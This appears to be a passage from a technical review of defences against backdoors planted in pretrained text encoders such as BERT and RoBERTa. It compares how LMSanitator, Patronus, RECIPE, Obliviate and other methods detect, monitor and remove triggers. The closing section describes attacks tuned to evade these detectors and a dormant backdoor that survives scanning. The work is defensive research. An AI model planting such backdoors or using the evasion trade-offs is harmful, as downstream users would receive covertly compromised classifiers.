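The search needs restarts because most attempts fail to converge. On a RoBERTa-large encoder with one planted vector, only about one in 20 attempts converged. Each restart begins from different entries in the encoder's vocabulary. The learning rate starts high, because the loss is nearly flat in most places, and drops to a hundredth of its initial value once the gradient becomes large.

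LMSanitator then discards a candidate if the inserted vectors contain numbers outside the range of the encoder's real token vectors, since no word could have that effect. It also discards candidates whose outputs moved far away without becoming alike, which happens in clean encoders too. If any candidate remains after 30 restarts, LMSanitator reports a backdoor.

Wei and colleagues tested this on 960 models, half of them clean, and the verdict was right 92.8% of the time. That total includes attacks on outputs other than [CLS]. For the 480 tests that concern [CLS], the accuracy was slightly lower, at 90.8%, and the errors were uneven:

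| Encoder | Clean models flagged | POR missed | NeuBA missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 7 of 60 | 2 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| RoBERTa-base | 9 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| BERT-large | 8 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| BERT-base | 0 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

LMSanitator missed only two of the 120 POR encoders, but it flagged 10% of the clean ones, which would be a serious problem for a public hub. If one checkpoint in 1,000 had a backdoor, scanning 1,000 of them would flag about 100 clean encoders along with the poisoned one. Individual users can tolerate a false alarm more easily because they can usually download another checkpoint.

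Wei's team also tested the method on the two public NeuBA models, which another team had poisoned. Using up to 1,000 restarts, they found 11 of the 12 target vectors, including all six in the RoBERTa model and five of the six in the BERT model. On 42 encoders that Wei's team had poisoned themselves, they found 239 of 252 target vectors.

### Checking outputs while the classifier runs

A user who wants to keep a poisoned encoder can store the vectors that LMSanitator found and compare only the signs of their entries with those of each new text's output. The monitor raises an alarm if more than 80% of the signs match those of a stored vector, which means at least 615 matches for a 768-entry output.

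Wei and colleagues calculate that a clean text has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁶ of passing this threshold, assuming that each sign matches half the time and independently of the others. That assumption isn't realistic, because different texts produce fairly similar [CLS] vectors, so their signs tend to match or miss together. The measured effect on accuracy is more convincing. In four test cases, the monitor changed clean accuracy by less than a tenth of a point on average.

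After an alarm, LMSanitator tries to remove the trigger. It deletes one word at a time and reruns the encoder to check whether the alarm stops. If it doesn't, LMSanitator tries runs of two words, and so on up to a set limit. Once the alarm stops, the classifier can label the remaining text correctly. The search is slow for a long email, but clean texts need only the sign comparison.

The monitor worked well against POR when the user trained soft prompts and left the encoder frozen. In 23 of 24 combinations of encoder and task, the ASR fell below 9%, even though an attack counted as successful if any one of six triggers worked. The exception was RoBERTa-large on Yelp reviews, at 23.6%. The monitor was less effective against NeuBA, with ASRs of up to 37.1%. Wei and colleagues suspect that some ordinary text also activates NeuBA's backdoors, so a text with one inserted trigger can produce a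 combination of target vectors that the monitor doesn't recognise.

These figures are a best case, since the team gave the monitor any target vectors that the search had missed.

Zhao and colleagues object that ordinary fine-tuning changes the encoder's outputs, so vectors found beforehand no longer match them. This is a fair criticism of the monitor, since in the AG News experiment described earlier, fully fine-tuning the encoder on 6,000 articles was enough to move its triggered outputs far from the target. The objection matters less for detection, because a user can scan the downloaded encoder before fine-tuning and reject it if the scan finds a backdoor. Wei's team also designed LMSanitator for frozen encoders, where the stored vectors remain much more useful.

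### Searching for the trigger words

Patronus, the defence that Zhao and colleagues propose, goes back to searching for trigger words. Fine-tuning may change the encoder's output for "cf", but the attacker still has to include "cf" in the input, so a list of triggers remains valid after fine-tuning.

Patronus starts its search with eight random words from the encoder's vocabulary. It inserts each into a set of clean texts, runs the encoder, and calculates a contrastive loss almost identical to the one UOR uses to plant backdoors, with one group of texts for each word and one for clean text. It then minimises this loss by changing the words, keeping fixed the encoder weights that an attacker would change.

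To choose a replacement, Patronus uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the current word's input vector. If that vector is e and the gradient is g, swapping in a word with vector e′ changes the loss by roughly:

(e′ − e) · g

Suppose the vectors have two entries, e is (0.2, 0.1) and g is (1, −2). Switching to a word with vector (0.1, 0.5) should lower the loss by 0.9, while switching to one with vector (0.3, 0.1) should raise it by 0.1. These estimates are approximate, so Patronus runs the encoder on the five most promising replacements for each word and keeps the three best combinations of words as it searches. After three updates, it records any triggers it has found, excludes them, and starts another round.

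Many triggers consist of several tokens, and replacing tokens one by one tends to produce strings that aren't words. Patronus therefore has a second mode that searches a list of 7,000 whole words.

Each suspicious word then has to pass two cosine-similarity tests. Inserting the word into a text must produce an output with a similarity below 0.4 to the original output. The outputs for different texts that contain the word must also have a similarity above 0.9 to one another. On a clean BERT, the search returned "smashwords" and "hailey", among others. Inserting "smashwords" left outputs 0.88 similar to the originals and 0.74 similar to one another, so it failed both tests.

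The exact thresholds don't matter much. The two tests were 98.7% accurate on a mixed set of normal words and real triggers. Accuracy stayed above 97% when Zhao and colleagues varied the first threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 and the second between 0.85 and 0.95. With the same thresholds, the tests were 95.3% accurate on GPT-Neo, a text generator.

### How well the word search works

Zhao and colleagues report that Patronus detected 435 of 436 poisoned encoders, missing one NeuBA model. Finding one trigger was enough to count an encoder as detected. Among the eight encoder families, recall was lowest for DeBERTa, at 98.3%.

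Finding all of an encoder's triggers is harder. Patronus found 99% to 100% of single-token triggers and 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers in five rounds of search. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a whole word spreads the backdoor over several tokens, which weakens the gradient for each token. The search took about 25 minutes to an hour per encoder on data-centre GPUs. A faster version took less than ten minutes but found only 59% to 78% of the whole-word triggers.

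LMSanitator found fewer triggers in the same comparison, at 90% to 93% for tokens and 61% to 76% for words. But Zhao's team had rebuilt it to search for words, and the main idea of the original design was to avoid that search. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which published method detects backdoors better.

The user also has to search for the right kind of trigger. When POR's triggers were single tokens, the whole-word search missed all four encoders tested, and the token search also has difficulty with POR's whole-word triggers. Running both searches solves this but takes longer. Both might still miss a phrase such as "Don Quixote", since the whole-word search tries only individual words from its list.

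Patronus raised no false alarms on 15 clean encoders, one of each model in the study. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of clean encoders would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 15. The result therefore doesn't show that Patronus is more reliable on clean encoders than LMSanitator, which had a false-alarm rate of 10% in a much larger test.

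Only about half of the words that Patronus flagged in poisoned encoders were planted triggers (41% for single tokens and 83% for whole words). The other flagged words don't make the verdict on the encoder wrong, but a user who blocks every text containing a flagged word will also block some legitimate texts.

### Retraining with the triggers

Removing the backdoor is fairly easy once a user knows the triggers. Zhao and colleagues test two methods. In one, adversarial fine-tuning, the user inserts the triggers into labelled training texts, keeps the correct labels, and trains on both the original and triggered versions. Ordinary fine-tuning data lacks these triggered texts.

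In adversarial pretraining, the user repairs the encoder before choosing a task. With h for the encoder's output, h′ for the output of a frozen copy of the poisoned encoder, and t for a trigger, the loss is:

L = Σ MSE(h(x ⊕ t), h(x)) + λ · Σ MSE(h(x), h′(x))

The first part makes the encoder give a text the same output with and without the trigger, and the second preserves its outputs for clean text. The method is POR's training method with the target vector replaced by the normal output. It needs no labels, and training BERT-base took three passes of about five and a half minutes each.

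The paper's table of results contains copying errors. Two other defences, RECIPE and BTU, have identical figures on five datasets under NeuBA and POR-1, and part of the row for adversarial pretraining under POR-1 repeats itself. The results for POR-2 show no such repeats. They also allow a direct comparison with three defences discussed below (ONION, RECIPE and X-GRAAD). The ASRs, in percent, were:

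| Dataset | Clean BERT | No defence | Pruning | ONION | RECIPE | X-GRAAD | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.0 | 99.6 | 59.9 | 58.0 | 18.2 | 90.5 | 10.2 |
| IMDB | 9.3 | 99.7 | 24.6 | 48.0 | 15.3 | 59.0 | 7.2 |
| OLID | 30.9 | 100 | 98.7 | 75.8 | 54.5 | 100 | 31.1 |
| Twitter | 7.4 | 99.7 | 24.6 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 92.2 | 8.2 |
| Enron | 0.4 | 35.4 | 15.5 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 35.0 | 1.0 |
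| Ling-Spam | 4.1 | 98.1 | 5.8 | 35.2 | 5.0 | 60.1 | 2.1 |
| SST-5 | 25.3 | 100 | 73.8 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 96.6 | 29.1 |
| AGNews | 5.6 | 91.4 | 72.6 | 38.5 | 13.9 | 95.4 | 1.4 |
| Yelp | 12.1 | 95.4 | 35.0 | 41.3 | 11.0 | 73.3 | 8.8 |

Adversarial fine-tuning lowered POR-2's attack success rate to at most four points above the clean baseline on every dataset, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Adversarial pretraining did nearly as well, except on OLID, where the attack success rate was still 45.6%.

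Adversarial fine-tuning and adversarial pretraining affect the encoder differently. In plots of the encoder's outputs, texts with triggers still formed their own clusters after adversarial fine-tuning, although the classifier now labelled them correctly. After adversarial pretraining, texts with triggers mixed with the clean texts. Adversarial pretraining would therefore suit a user who plans to build several classifiers, since adversarial fine-tuning repairs only one at a time.

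The effect on triggers that the search misses is less certain. Zhao and colleagues argue that retraining on most of the triggers also disables the rest, because all of them lead to a shared region of outputs. But POR gives each trigger its own target vector, so correcting the response to one trigger might not correct the response to another. The paper doesn't report a separate ASR for the missed triggers, which would settle the question.

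### Filtering suspicious inputs

A classifier's owner can also check incoming texts without changing the model. ONION, the best-known filter of this kind, uses a separate language model to measure perplexity, which is high when a text looks unlikely. If deleting a word lowers the perplexity a lot, ONION removes that word. The method needs no knowledge of the backdoor, and it should catch a stray "cf" in a film review.

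Rare words are often legitimate, and removing them lowers accuracy. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, ONION lowered the accuracy of a POR-poisoned BERT on SST-2 from about 92% to 79%, while 58% to 61% of the attacks still succeeded. On Enron, accuracy fell by only about one point because the emails are long and one deleted word matters less.

Kim and colleagues measured a loss of only about two points on SST-2, but accuracy on hate-speech detection fell from around 91% to between 71% and 78%. A language model may flag slurs and unusual spellings as errors, but the classifier relies on them to detect hate speech. The two teams' very different results on SST-2 suggest that they set the filter to different strengths. An attacker can evade ONION by choosing a trigger that fits naturally into the text.

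Another filter, PSIM, flags texts that get an unusually confident prediction from an extra model built for the task. Kim and colleagues found that it sometimes stopped POR completely and sometimes hardly affected it. With LoRA on AG News, the best of six triggers still succeeded 99.7% of the time, but the average over all six was 16.7%, or about one sixth, so PSIM had evidently caught five triggers and missed the other.

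A possible explanation is that each trigger produces a nearly fixed [CLS] vector. If the extra model uses the same poisoned encoder, all texts containing a given trigger get nearly the same scores and confidence, so a confidence threshold catches all of them or none. To evade the threshold, an attacker who has planted several triggers needs only one that produces moderate confidence.

X-GRAAD identifies tokens that stand out in both the model's attention and its gradients, then adds noise to weaken them. Its paper reports strong results against BadPre, the untargeted attack that corrupts fill-in-the-blank answers. In Zhao's tests it did poorly against POR. POR-2's ASR stayed above 90% on five of nine datasets, and on AGNews it was slightly higher with the defence than without. Zhao's team was running another group's method as a baseline, so it is unclear whether POR is harder for X-GRAAD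 to stop or the defence needed different settings.

### Repairs that don't need the triggers

RECIPE continues an encoder's pretraining on a small amount of clean text, with a penalty that shrinks the weights. Training on clean text helps preserve the weights the encoder needs for ordinary language, while the penalty shrinks the others, ideally including those that maintain the backdoor.

RECIPE was the strongest of the other defences in the POR-2 comparison. It brought the ASR to within about ten points of the clean baseline on seven of nine datasets and lowered accuracy by at most one point on eight. It was weakest on OLID and SST-5, where POR-2 still succeeded more than half the time. RECIPE doesn't depend on a successful search, so it is attractive for triggers that Patronus might miss.

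RECIPE works less well if the user then keeps the encoder frozen. Kim and colleagues applied it to a POR-poisoned RoBERTa and trained small added modules for SST-2. They counted an attack as successful if any of six triggers worked. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 32% with adapters, 25% with LoRA and 13% with prefix-tuning, while accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Shrinking the weights also damages useful features, which full fine-tuning can rebuild but which stay damaged if the encoder is frozen.

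Kim and colleagues designed Obliviate for this situation. It leaves the poisoned encoder as it is and adds two terms to the loss for training the added parameters:

L = L_task − λ₁ · Σ ‖W‖ + λ₂ · Σ ‖a‖

L_task is the normal loss for the user's task. The second term rewards large weights W in the added modules, to increase their influence relative to the frozen encoder. These modules start with small values, which normally lets the encoder's backdoor dominate.

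The third term discourages the [CLS] position from concentrating its attention on any one token, as it does on a trigger. It does this by penalizing the length ‖a‖, where a is the list of weights with which [CLS] attends to the tokens in each attention head. These weights add up to 1, so ‖a‖ is smallest when attention is spread evenly. With ten tokens, ‖a‖ is about 0.32 for even attention and 1 for attention to a single token. Training uses only clean texts, but the more even attention can carry over to texts with triggers.

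Without Obliviate, at least one of six POR or NeuBA triggers worked on more than 98% of the texts in every RoBERTa test. With Obliviate, the figure was at most 9.1% across both attacks, three datasets and all three kinds of added module. The defence lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points in these tests. On clean encoders it lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points, so users could apply it as a precaution without first checking for a backdoor.

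Larger weights always lower the second term of the loss, so the total doesn't settle at a minimum, and too much training can harm the classifier. Kim and colleagues therefore use the standard training length for each kind of module. They also choose the largest λ₁ and λ₂ that lower validation accuracy by no more than two points. A user can measure this accuracy without knowing any triggers.

Obliviate also protects only the classifier that the user trains with it. The encoder's weights still contain the backdoor, so another classifier built on the same encoder would need its own protection.

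### Attacks designed to evade a defence

All three teams that proposed a defence also tested it against attacks modified to defeat it. Kim and colleagues found that Obliviate still kept the attack success rate on SST-2 between 5% and 11%. The modifications also weakened the attack. With LoRA, it succeeded only 66% of the time without any defence.

Zhao and colleagues tried three modifications to NeuBA and POR. Only one kept a high attack success rate (ASR), and only with POR. Patronus still had an overall recall of 91.7% against it, and retraining reduced its ASR on four tasks from 62–100% to 8% or less.

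LMSanitator had more trouble. One modification lowered detection to between 77% and 93% on RoBERTa-large, though detection stayed at 90% or above on the other three encoders. A second let the attacker trade strength for concealment. Wei and colleagues tested it on POR-poisoned RoBERTa-base encoders and AG News:

| Setting | Encoders detected | ASR | Trigger gives its expected label | Clean accuracy |
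|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Stronger | 50% | 78% | 38% | 89% |
| Stronger still | 3% | 41% | 18% | 88% |
| Strongest | 0% | 21% | 10% | 85% |

As the encoder becomes harder to detect, its triggers stop leading reliably to one label, so an attacker who wants a particular label gains little. The method is more useful for simply causing mistakes. At the third setting, LMSanitator missed 97% of the encoders, and triggers still caused errors in 41% of texts. A user who knows how accurate a clean encoder should be might notice the lower accuracy.

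A determined attacker could probably do better than these tests suggest, because each team chose the attacks against its own defence and had little reason to keep looking for stronger ones. Scanning an encoder before fine-tuning may also miss some backdoors. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built image encoders whose backdoor stays dormant until the victim fine-tunes them, although the attacker needs data similar to the victim's.
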